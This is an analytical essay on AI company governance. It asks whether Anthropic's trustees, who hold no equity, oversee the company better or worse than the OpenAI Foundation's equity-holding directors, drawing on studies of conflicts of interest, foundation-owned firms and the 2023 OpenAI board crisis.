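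But the foundation would still have $292.5 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months. At that pace, $292.5 billion would last 195 years without any investment returns. The foundation could therefore afford to lose a tenth of its money, and the loss would matter to its directors mainly if they planned to spend much faster.

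The 50% row comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's argument, recounted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI replied that the foundation also has the warrant. Mowshowitz may be right about what the nonprofit deserved, but a larger stake would also have doubled the foundation's financial loss when caution lowers OpenAI's value. The public can want a charity to get its fair share of OpenAI without wanting that charity to decide when OpenAI should slow down.

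### The argument for having no stake

The case for an overseer like the trust has four steps:

1. Equity makes its owner richer when the company grows.
2. Restraint can slow a company's growth.
3. People and institutions lean toward whatever pays them.
4. An overseer without equity will therefore judge restraint more fairly.

Equity holders gain when a company grows and lose when it collapses, but most of an AI company's decisions are about how fast to grow, not whether it will survive.

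Restraint is sometimes expensive, and the argument requires no more than that. A company that holds a model back for three months while its rivals release theirs will probably lose customers, and the trust was designed for that sort of case. In other cases, a reputation for caution could win customers, such as a bank or a hospital that worries about using AI.

The claim that people tend to favor what pays them has the most evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they negotiated over real money. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge had awarded, and a close prediction earned a bonus.

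When students learned their role before reading the file, those playing the motorcyclist expected about $18,600 more than those playing the driver. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

Both groups had the same stake by the time they made their predictions, so most of the bias must have come from reading the evidence with a stake already in mind. OpenAI requires its directors to set aside stockholders' returns when they decide about safety. Even if that rule is sincere, it may come too late, because the directors will already have spent months reading test results while responsible for a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees have no equity from the day they join. But the students stood to win a few dollars for themselves, so the experiment can't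 show how large the effect would be for an experienced director of a charity.

Medical research shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Industry-funded studies reported favorable results 27% more often than other studies, and favorable conclusions 34% more often. Companies may choose to fund trials of products that are more likely to work, which could explain part of the difference, but this would not so easily explain why the conclusions were more favorable than the results.

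The best test of actual overseers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories there. For a randomly chosen half, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

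Those results support fixed pay that does not depend on pleasing the company, but they don't isolate its effect. The auditors also knew that someone might check their work, and in the second year they could earn more for accuracy. The trust has only some of these safeguards. Its trustees gain nothing from a high share price, but their fees probably come from Anthropic, and nobody rechecks their work.

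Research on executives' stock is less clear. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, compared chief executives who had a lot of equity with similar ones who had less. They found no sign that more equity led to more accounting problems, and some sign that it led to fewer. But stockholders have much more reason to want honest accounts than to prevent harm to outsiders, because an accounting scandal usually hurts the company itself.

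This evidence may apply less well to an institution like the OpenAI Foundation, because the students and auditors stood to gain personally. The foundation is a charity and can't legally share its wealth among its directors, so if it lost $32.5 billion, none of them would personally lose money. Directors might still care about the money because it pays for research they believe in, or because running the country's largest charity is more impressive than running its fifth largest. These motives are real, but for most people they are probably weaker than the incentive of owning stock.

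An overseer without equity can also be unfair by being too cautious. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research but has a small chance of causing serious harm. If the trustees accept its release and it causes harm, they will have to explain why, but if they hold it back, the patients it would have helped will never know. Drug regulators have long faced this imbalance, and critics say it makes them too slow. A stake in growth would discourage such caution, but only by coincidence, since it rewards a profitable entertainment app as much as a cure.

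The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that removing equity takes away one well-documented bias toward growth, but not "more fairly" as a general conclusion. The growth bias is probably the more dangerous of the two for a company under heavy pressure to release models quickly.

### Foundations that own companies

Northern Europe has decades of experience with industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that own a controlling stake in a business. Well-known examples include the Danish foundations that control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Industrial foundations are rarer in the United States, partly because a 1969 tax law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from owning more than 20% of a business. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it can own more.

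These foundations are a useful comparison because each has a very large financial interest in the company, but its board members don't own the foundation and can't keep its gains for themselves.

Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other listed companies there on risk-adjusted stock returns, accounting profits or market value. This is encouraging for the trust because it shows that people with no personal claim on profits can oversee a business competently, even though economists might expect them to be lazy. But the study measured financial performance, so it provides little evidence about how foundations behave when profit and public safety conflict.

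In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied why some foundations do better than others. They used data on 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and scored how separate each foundation's board was from the company the foundation owned. Overlap between the two boards, for example, lowered the score. Companies performed better when the separation was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen think it helps a foundation's board judge the company objectively.

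By that measure, the trust's design is better than the OpenAI Foundation's. No trustee sits on Anthropic's board, while seven of the foundation's original eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Those seven would have to decide as overseers whether they had made a mistake as directors. But the Danish data show only a correlation, and well-run foundations might be more likely to keep their boards separate.

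The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of its votes, recently intervened when the company's share price fell. By May 2025 the price had fallen by more than half in less than a year, as the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. The company cited the share price when it announced that its chief executive would leave, and the foundation asked for more influence on the board. In October the company's chair and six other independent directors said they would step down, after they and the foundation had failed to agree on how many directors to replace. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company.

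The foundation may well have been right, since Novo Nordisk was struggling and a responsible owner should respond to that. The case shows that a charity with a scientific and humanitarian mission can move very quickly when its main asset loses value, but it doesn't show that the charity would be slow to act on a safety problem. Still, directors see a falling share price every day, and they usually don't get daily updates on a growing risk to the public.

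### Three replies on behalf of foundations

A foundation that owns equity can spend its wealth on the public. If OpenAI's value rises by $100 billion, a foundation with a 26% stake gains $26 billion, which it can use for research on disease or AI safety. Its interest in growth is therefore partly a public interest, unlike a private investor's. Anthropic's trust has no equity, so its trustees have no such wealth to give away.

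This reply is right about what the foundation could do, but the amounts so far are small. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. 金融界 reports $1 billion for 2026, of which the foundation has already paid out several hundred million dollars. A private foundation in the US must spend about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion, but that rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

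Generous grants also don't show whether a particular release is safe. A director who thinks about the medical research that OpenAI's growth could fund has an unselfish reason to approve a risky model, and may find that reason harder to resist than a selfish one.

A foundation could diversify by selling OpenAI stock and buying other assets. If it sold half of a $325 billion stake, its loss from a 10% fall in the stock would drop from $32.5 billion to $16.25 billion. If it sold everything, including the warrant, it would have no direct stake in the company, much like the trust, but it would still have a huge budget of its own. It might not have to give up control, because its right to choose directors comes from special voting rights.

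That would arguably be a better design than either of the existing ones. The foundation could hire its own researchers, and it wouldn't need OpenAI's money or a high OpenAI share price to pay them. But getting there would require large share sales, which other investors might take as a bad sign, and the foundation would give up the growth that its leaders expect will fund its mission.

In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company to diversify, because more than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale, local people protested, and the trustees gave up. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) found that news of the possible sale raised Hershey's share price by more than 25%, after adjusting for market movements, and that the attorney general's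 intervention then reduced the company's value by about $2.7 billion. Public enforcement is usually an advantage of charities over purpose trusts, but an attorney general who answers to local voters can also keep a charity tied to a single company.

A catastrophe caused by one of OpenAI's models could destroy the company and most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth. A foundation that expects to hold its stock for decades has a financial reason to avoid such a catastrophe, unlike a trader who plans to sell next month.

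The strength of that reason depends on the chance of disaster. If a delay would certainly cost OpenAI 10% of its value but prevent a disaster that would make its shares worthless, the foundation would lose $32.5 billion from the delay or $325 billion from the disaster. On purely financial grounds, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above 10%.

If the disaster also did $5 trillion of damage to other people, the total loss would be $6.25 trillion, including the company's $1.25 trillion. The delay would cost OpenAI's owners $125 billion in total. Ignoring any benefits the public loses by waiting, the delay is worthwhile for society as a whole if the chance of disaster is above 2%. At a risk of 5%, the foundation would do better financially if OpenAI released the model without delay, even though society would be better off with the delay.

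Long-term ownership narrows the gap between private and public interests but doesn't close it, because a share can't lose more than its full value. The foundation's mission should make its directors count the other $5 trillion too. But then the mission, not the equity, protects the public, and the equity conflicts with the mission for every risk between 2% and 10%. The trustees would also have to rely on their mission and judgment to find the right threshold, but they wouldn't have a financial interest in choosing the wrong one.

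### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic also has charitable money, in the Public Benefit Fund, which it announced eight days before it filed publicly for its listing. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of the company's shares to the fund and ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving.

Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading of the announcement and the filing, gives the contribution as 846,840,960 shares of nonvoting Class N stock, worth about $70.3 billion at the offering price of $83. That is slightly less than 5% of the $1.5 trillion valuation because Anthropic measured the 5% in June and has sold new shares since.

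KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, including the fund's 5%. The rest comes from the founders' pledges to donate 80% of their equity and from a program that matches employees' pledges, in which about half of the staff take part. Anthropic did not say how much each source contributes. The seven founders had about 240 million shares each, so their pledges should come to around 8% of the company, leaving about 7% for employees and matching. The total is not far below the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, but no single charity holds all of Anthropic's 20%.

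Anthropic's board may also add up to 2% more to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offering price. The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, about 10% below the first milestone. The table gives rough values, assuming the board always adds the maximum and the number of other shares stays the same.

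| Share price | Largest share of Anthropic in the fund | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | 5% | $75 billion |
| $124.50 | 7% | $158 billion |
| $186.75 | 9% | $304 billion |
| $280.13 | 11% | $557 billion |

From the first row to the last, the share price a little more than triples, but the fund's value grows more than sevenfold. Like OpenAI's warrant, the milestones give a charitable fund a much greater financial interest in growth than ordinary stock would. Anthropic presents them as an alternative to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives. The charitable fund is a better use of the money, though whoever runs it will have a reason to watch the share price closely.

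Anthropic's trustees have no direct say over the fund's grants. If a safety delay cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the fund would lose about $7 billion, but the trustees would not have to make up the difference. At OpenAI, by contrast, the directors who can stop a release also run the charity that would bear the financial loss.

The German engineering company Bosch has separated money and control in a similar way for decades. Its charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes. A separate partnership with almost no capital has about 93% of the votes. The partners include current and former Bosch executives, so the overseers are not independent of management. Anthropic's trustees come from outside the company, which makes its version more promising.

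The separation is still incomplete, because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity to be able to choose among different kinds of giving. In effect, the company owns about 5% of itself, and no money reaches the public until the fund sells or gives away its shares. A charity's assets are legally committed to charitable purposes, a commitment attorneys general can enforce. Unless Anthropic adopts binding rules, a future board could presumably slow the fund's giving to almost nothing or take the shares back.

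Stockholders' role in the fund is also uncertain. Anthropic said the contribution was subject to their approval, but Token Runner notes that the filing eight days later described the shares as already contributed and did not mention a vote.

Anthropic's board controls the company's safety decisions and, for now, its $70 billion charitable fund. The trust elects most of that board. The directors would see the fund shrink if they voted to hold back a model, which is the OpenAI Foundation's problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance. It could remove most of this conflict of interest by giving the fund its own board, with no members in common with the company's, and by making the gift of shares irrevocable.

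## Whether having no stake weakens the trust's leverage

Owning no part of Anthropic gives the trustees one less reason to favor growth, but it may also weaken the trust by giving them less reason to work hard and fewer ways to win a dispute.

The argument that having no stake weakens the trust's leverage starts with the trustees' incentive to be attentive. Overseeing an AI company takes a lot of reading and many awkward questions, and a trustee who misses a serious problem loses no money when it comes to light. Even an attentive trustee has no wealth to spend on hiring staff, testing a model or fighting a long lawsuit, and depends on Anthropic for most of the facts. The trust also has no ordinary shares to use in a general shareholder vote or threaten to sell. Its likely opponents own billions of dollars of stock and would lose money whenever the trust slowed the company down.

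One of these claims could be true and another false. For example, a trustee could be diligent but have no budget, or have a large budget and never use it.

### Do directors who own stock monitor better?

Economists have studied company directors much more than trustees. In *Corporate Governance and Firm Performance* (2008), Bhagat and Bolton measured how much stock the median director owned at large US companies between 1990 and 2004. Companies whose directors owned more stock performed better, and their boards were more likely to replace the chief executive when the company did badly. This supports the worry about the trust, because replacing a failing executive is unpleasant work that a board can easily postpone. But directors may buy more shares in companies they already watch closely, and although Bhagat and Bolton tried to correct for this statistically, some of the effect may remain.

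Most outside directors don't have much at stake anyway. Yermack (2004), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, estimated that directors of Fortune 500 companies gain or lose about 11 cents for every $1,000 change in the company's value. This includes their pay, the risk of losing their seat and their chances of joining other boards. If a $10 billion company lost a tenth of its value, a typical director would therefore lose about $110,000, which is not a huge amount for someone already wealthy.

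Small payments can still make people work harder, even if they aren't in stock. In *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (2008), Adams and Ferreira found that directors were less likely to have poor attendance at companies that paid higher fees for each board meeting, although these fees averaged only about $1,000. Attendance is a weak measure of oversight, but directors need to be at a meeting to ask questions.

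Prestige has a similar effect. Masulis and Mobbs (2014), in *Independent Director Incentives*, studied people who sat on several boards. When one of their companies rose in prestige relative to the others, they attended more of its meetings. Boards were also quicker to dismiss a struggling company's chief executive when more of their independent directors considered that seat among their most prestigious. Few positions are more prestigious than overseeing a company worth $1.5 trillion, so reputation may give the trustees much of the motivation that directors elsewhere get from stock.

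Owning stock can also lead people to watch for the wrong danger. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), found no evidence that banks whose chief executives' incentives were closer to stockholders' did better in the 2008 crisis, and some evidence that they did worse. The executives had a strong financial reason to look for the problem but missed it, and they lost enormous sums because they had not sold their shares beforehand.

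Directors who own stock therefore probably monitor profits somewhat better. None of these studies measured whether these directors notice risks to the public, which is what Anthropic's trustees most need to do. The long vacancies on the trust and the board give reason to doubt the trustees' diligence, but giving them stock would be an odd remedy, because it would reward them for watching the share price.

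### Money, facts and votes

The trust depends on Anthropic for money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, understand that the company must give it a modest amount to cover its expenses. A budget large enough for serious work would be small by Anthropic's standards. Ten researchers at $600,000 each, $4 million of computing and $5 million for lawyers would cost $15 million a year. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, nearly 8,000 times as much. But the trustees would have to ask management for the $15 million.

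Owning shares would give the trust little additional access to information. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but a shareholding does not entitle them to the results of safety tests. The trustees can already ask for any information that suits their purpose, a much broader right than ordinary stockholders have. They may not know what to ask for, but owning stock would not solve that problem.

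The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but having no financial stake does prevent it from suing the directors over how they balance profit against the public benefit. Only stockholders with at least $2 million of Anthropic stock can bring such a suit, and the trust's one share has no economic value.

But the missing right to sue may not be very useful. According to *AI Governance*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Variant, no court has enforced a company's public benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first public benefit statute. A stockholder who wins can get an order to change course but no money. Variant suggests writing missions that a court could measure, such as a promise to release the most advanced models only after a named safety evaluation. The right to sue would be much more useful with a promise like that.

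The trust can defend its powers in court without a financial stake. Under Delaware law, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who is validly a director. If management refused to seat someone the trustees had elected, the trust could bring the case with a single share, even one with no monetary value, though it would still have to pay its lawyers.

The lack of ordinary votes matters even less for now. Even if the trust owned every Class A share, the founders' Class F share would outvote it in a vote on the three general seats, as long as the founders agreed. The trust's votes would start to matter if the founders disagreed or the Class F share lapsed.

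The trust's opponents have more effective ways to apply pressure than voting. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stock, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so holding back a profitable model might cost Anthropic some of that money. Zinner puts the remaining financing at only $10 billion after Google's share purchase in November. Anthropic could probably manage without that for a while, because it has far more cash than the about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 30. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, so it can't ignore its suppliers and investors for long.

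Zinner notes that there is no sign of suppliers using their contracts to pressure Anthropic. Still, their ability to do so is the most convincing part of the leverage argument, because suppliers can withhold things Anthropic needs to operate and the trustees have nothing of that kind to withhold.

### Too little or too much

Legal scholars have mostly worried that overseers like the trustees will give in to pressure. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School wrote in 2023, after OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove its chief executive, that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much cash. Fried and Reiter extend this critique to pressure from business partners, founders and employees who own stock.

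Tallarita's earlier research explains why he is skeptical. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) covers two decades of private equity buyouts in US states that let directors consider employees and communities as well as stockholders. Directors bargained for higher prices for stockholders and often for benefits for executives and themselves, but obtained very little for anyone else. Being allowed to protect other people had little effect while the directors' incentives stayed the same.

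The trust changes one of those incentives, because stockholders no longer elect most of the directors. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast about the company's filing, Tallarita and Kevin Frazier discussed the disinterested trustees and what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. What could make that commitment last is a better question than whether the trustees own stock. If they did, Anthropic would need just as much capital, and they would have a personal reason to give investors what they wanted.

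Fried and Reiter, also at Harvard, have the opposite worry. They call bodies like the trust "agents without principals" and argue that people who answer to nobody may do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to give it an independent board whose members chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

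The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. Then, in July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever's stock fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over the next six months. Seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Some of the stock's fall was due to Unilever's failed bid for a large consumer health business in January 2022, which investors also disliked.

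The board did not get what it wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream there permanently. After Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, the new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

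Fried and Reiter count only three companies with overseers of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three overseers have failed publicly, which is worrying, but the sample is tiny, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Their examples weaken the idea that overseers without a stake will be passive. The Ben & Jerry's board fought Unilever, a much richer company, for years. It lost because Unilever controlled the business and could arrange the sales without the board.

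### OpenAI's board against everyone else

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is the closest test of whether overseers with legal control but little or no equity can prevail at an AI company. At the time, a nonprofit's directors had full control of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. Only a minority of the directors could have a financial interest in the subsidiary, though the nonprofit had a claim on profits above a cap. Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion. Investors had been warned in writing that it would be wise to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

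Fried and Reiter give the sequence of events:

- **November 17.** At noon, four of the six directors tell chief executive Sam Altman on a video call that they are dismissing him and removing him from the board. They are chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft learns of it only minutes earlier. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigns in protest, and technology chief Mira Murati becomes interim chief executive.
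- **November 18.** Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, press for Altman's return.
- **November 19.** The board refuses and replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI team there.
- **November 20.** About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns. Murati and Sutskever both sign the letter, and Sutskever publicly regrets his part in the dismissal.
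- **November 22.** The board gives in. Altman returns as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo leaves, and two new directors join. Microsoft also gets the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors appear to have acted partly because they thought Altman was commercializing products too quickly and keeping too much from them, though personal tensions may also have contributed. During the dispute, an executive told them that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the board's mission.

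Directors with a lot of OpenAI stock might never have said that, or dismissed Altman at all. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have started the crisis. Having little or no stake may therefore have made the board more willing to act. But the board lost within five days, even though no investor or employee had a legal right to remove a director.

OpenAI's board lost because 91% of the staff were prepared to leave and Microsoft was prepared to hire them. Money was part of the employees' motive, since Altman's dismissal put in doubt Thrive's planned purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But many employees also trusted Altman, and the board said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board could have given a better explanation without spending any money.

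Altman was not supposed to have a financial interest in OpenAI either. He won because employees and Microsoft supported him, and owning stock would have added little to their support.

Shares in OpenAI would not have helped the nonprofit much. A quarter of the company would have been worth $21.5 billion at the planned valuation, but most of that value would have been lost if the staff had left. Cash would have been more useful, because with $770 million the board could have offered every employee $1 million to stay. That offer might still have failed, since Microsoft could have offered more.

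Anthropic's design shares some of these weaknesses and avoids others.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's directors | The company's board, on which the trust elects four of seven |
| Overseers' own equity | Little or none | None |
| Investors' legal power over the overseers | None | A possible override by a large enough stockholder vote |
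| Employees' legal power | None | A vote in some disputes over one board seat |
| Largest outside owner and supplier | Microsoft, with 49% | Amazon, with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4% |
| Employees' stock | Private, with a sale pending | Listed on Nasdaq |

Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss a chief executive quickly, because they first have to convince directors who don't work for them, and this makes a rash decision less likely. The company also relies on more than one large supplier, so no single partner has quite the position Microsoft had with OpenAI. But Google and Amazon both develop AI and could hire Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic's seven founders would probably be at least as good as Altman at persuading the staff to follow them.

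Fried and Reiter think the override makes a similar crisis at Anthropic much less likely, because trustees who fear removal will avoid extreme decisions and investors can lawfully resist such decisions. They may be right, but the override would then also leave the public less protected in a case where an extreme decision was correct.

After the crisis, Murati and Sutskever left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter suggest that the board may have made OpenAI less safe, because the executive it distrusted stayed while some of the people most concerned about safety left.

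### A release the trustees want to stop

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in 30 days. Its tests show that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but that the company's safeguards block nearly all requests for such help. Management thinks this is good enough, while the trustees disagree.

Under the company's safety policy, management should give the trustees its reasoning and evidence before the release. Advance notice matters because withdrawing a model after someone has misused it may be too late. Money would help a great deal at this stage, because the trustees could hire their own specialists to try to break the safeguards. Without specialists, they have to judge a report written by the people who want to release the model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting outside evaluators who work inside the company. Those evaluators could fill much of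 this gap if they briefed the trustees directly.

The trustees then advise the chief executive to wait, and he disagrees. He doesn't have to follow their advice, but he doesn't want them to resign in protest. If a former Federal Reserve chair left the trust and said he could not support the release, Anthropic's value might easily fall by 5%, or $75 billion at the offering price. The trustees can push down the share price with a short statement, much as large investors can by selling their shares, though confidentiality duties would probably limit what the trustees could say. Personal wealth would add little to this leverage, and a trustee with a lot of Anthropic stock might hesitate to speak.

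The four Class T directors can now put a delay to a board vote, and it passes 4–3 if all four support it. The trust's influence comes from having chosen directors who understand the danger, and money can't buy it another vote. But if one of the four seats belonged to Daniela Amodei, as Fried and Reiter think it did in April 2026, the trust's majority would depend on an executive who had probably already approved the release.

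Suppose one Class T director sides with management and the delay fails 3–4. The trustees can remove that director by voting their single share, and if they elect a replacement who agrees with them, the delay would pass 4–3 in a second vote. The founders could not easily respond by adding friendly directors. Fried and Reiter found that, before the listing, Anthropic's charter allowed a change in the board's size only if the trust consented or elected at least half of any new directors.

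A replacement who arrived on day 31 would be too late, so the trustees would need a willing candidate and a good lawyer within days, especially if the director held the one seat for which employees can reject the trust's choice. A modest budget would help with both, and would matter most if management disputed the removal, because the trust might then be asking Anthropic to pay for a lawsuit against the company.

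If the trustees win the vote, stockholders may try to overrule them. Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back when humanity is really in danger, because investors would also be at risk and would fear public criticism. This is too optimistic for a case like this one, where management tells investors that the danger is under control. Few stockholders could check whether the trustees or the executives were right.

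To block an override by owning stock, the trust would need just over 15% of the general vote if the old 85% threshold still applied. That would take about 30% of all Class A shares, making the trust one of Anthropic's largest investors and defeating the purpose of an overseer without a financial stake. The trust would spend far less by convincing the founders, who could block such an override themselves.

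Even if the trustees win at every step, a rival might release an equally dangerous model the next month. Fried and Reiter think oversight at one or two companies will do little for society, since other companies will take the opportunities those companies give up. That seems too strong, because a month's delay could give Anthropic time to fix its safeguards, and a public dispute would warn regulators about the rival's model as well as Anthropic's.

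### What shares would and would not fix

A right to elect directors doesn't depend on wealth. The British government, for example, holds a special share with a face value of £1 in the defense company BAE Systems, and nobody can change the company's limits on foreign control without the government's consent. Paying a dividend on the share wouldn't make it a stronger safeguard. But BAE has other reasons to respect the government's wishes, because the government also makes the law and buys BAE's products, while Anthropic's trustees have only their legal rights and their reputations.

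If the trust held $1.5 billion of ordinary Anthropic stock, or 0.1% of the company, it could sue over the balance of interests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, so the trust would have no regular income from the stock and would have to sell shares to hire anyone. It would still have four board seats, and its share of the general vote would be too small to matter. Its stake would also lose $150 million in value if a safety decision cut the share price by 10%.

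| Weakness | Main cause | Would shares fix it? | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees lose no money if they miss a problem | No stake | Partly, but they would mostly watch the share price | Publish attendance and a record of their work |
| The trust can't sue over the balance of interests | No stake | Yes, with $2 million of stock | A contract that lets the trust enforce specific safety promises |
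| The trust has no staff of its own | No independent budget | Only if it sold them | A cash endowment |
| Management knows more than the trustees | Poor information | No | Outside evaluators who report to the trust |
| Others can overrule the trust | Override terms | Only with a huge holding | A higher threshold or a waiting period |
| Employees and suppliers can walk away | Anthropic's dependence on them | No | Explain decisions early and have replacements ready |

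Most of the trust's weaknesses would therefore remain if it owned stock. The clearest exception is the right to sue, but that is the least valuable item in the table as long as public benefit missions remain this vague.

An independent budget would strengthen the trust's leverage more than any plausible shareholding would. If Anthropic gave the trust a single endowment of $1 billion, less than 1% of what the company kept from the November share sales, and the trust invested it in government bonds paying 4%, it would earn $40 million a year. That is more than twice the $15 million budget for researchers, computing and lawyers, so the trustees would never have to ask management for money. The endowment should not include Anthropic stock, because the trust would need its lawyers most in a crisis, when the share price would probably be falling.
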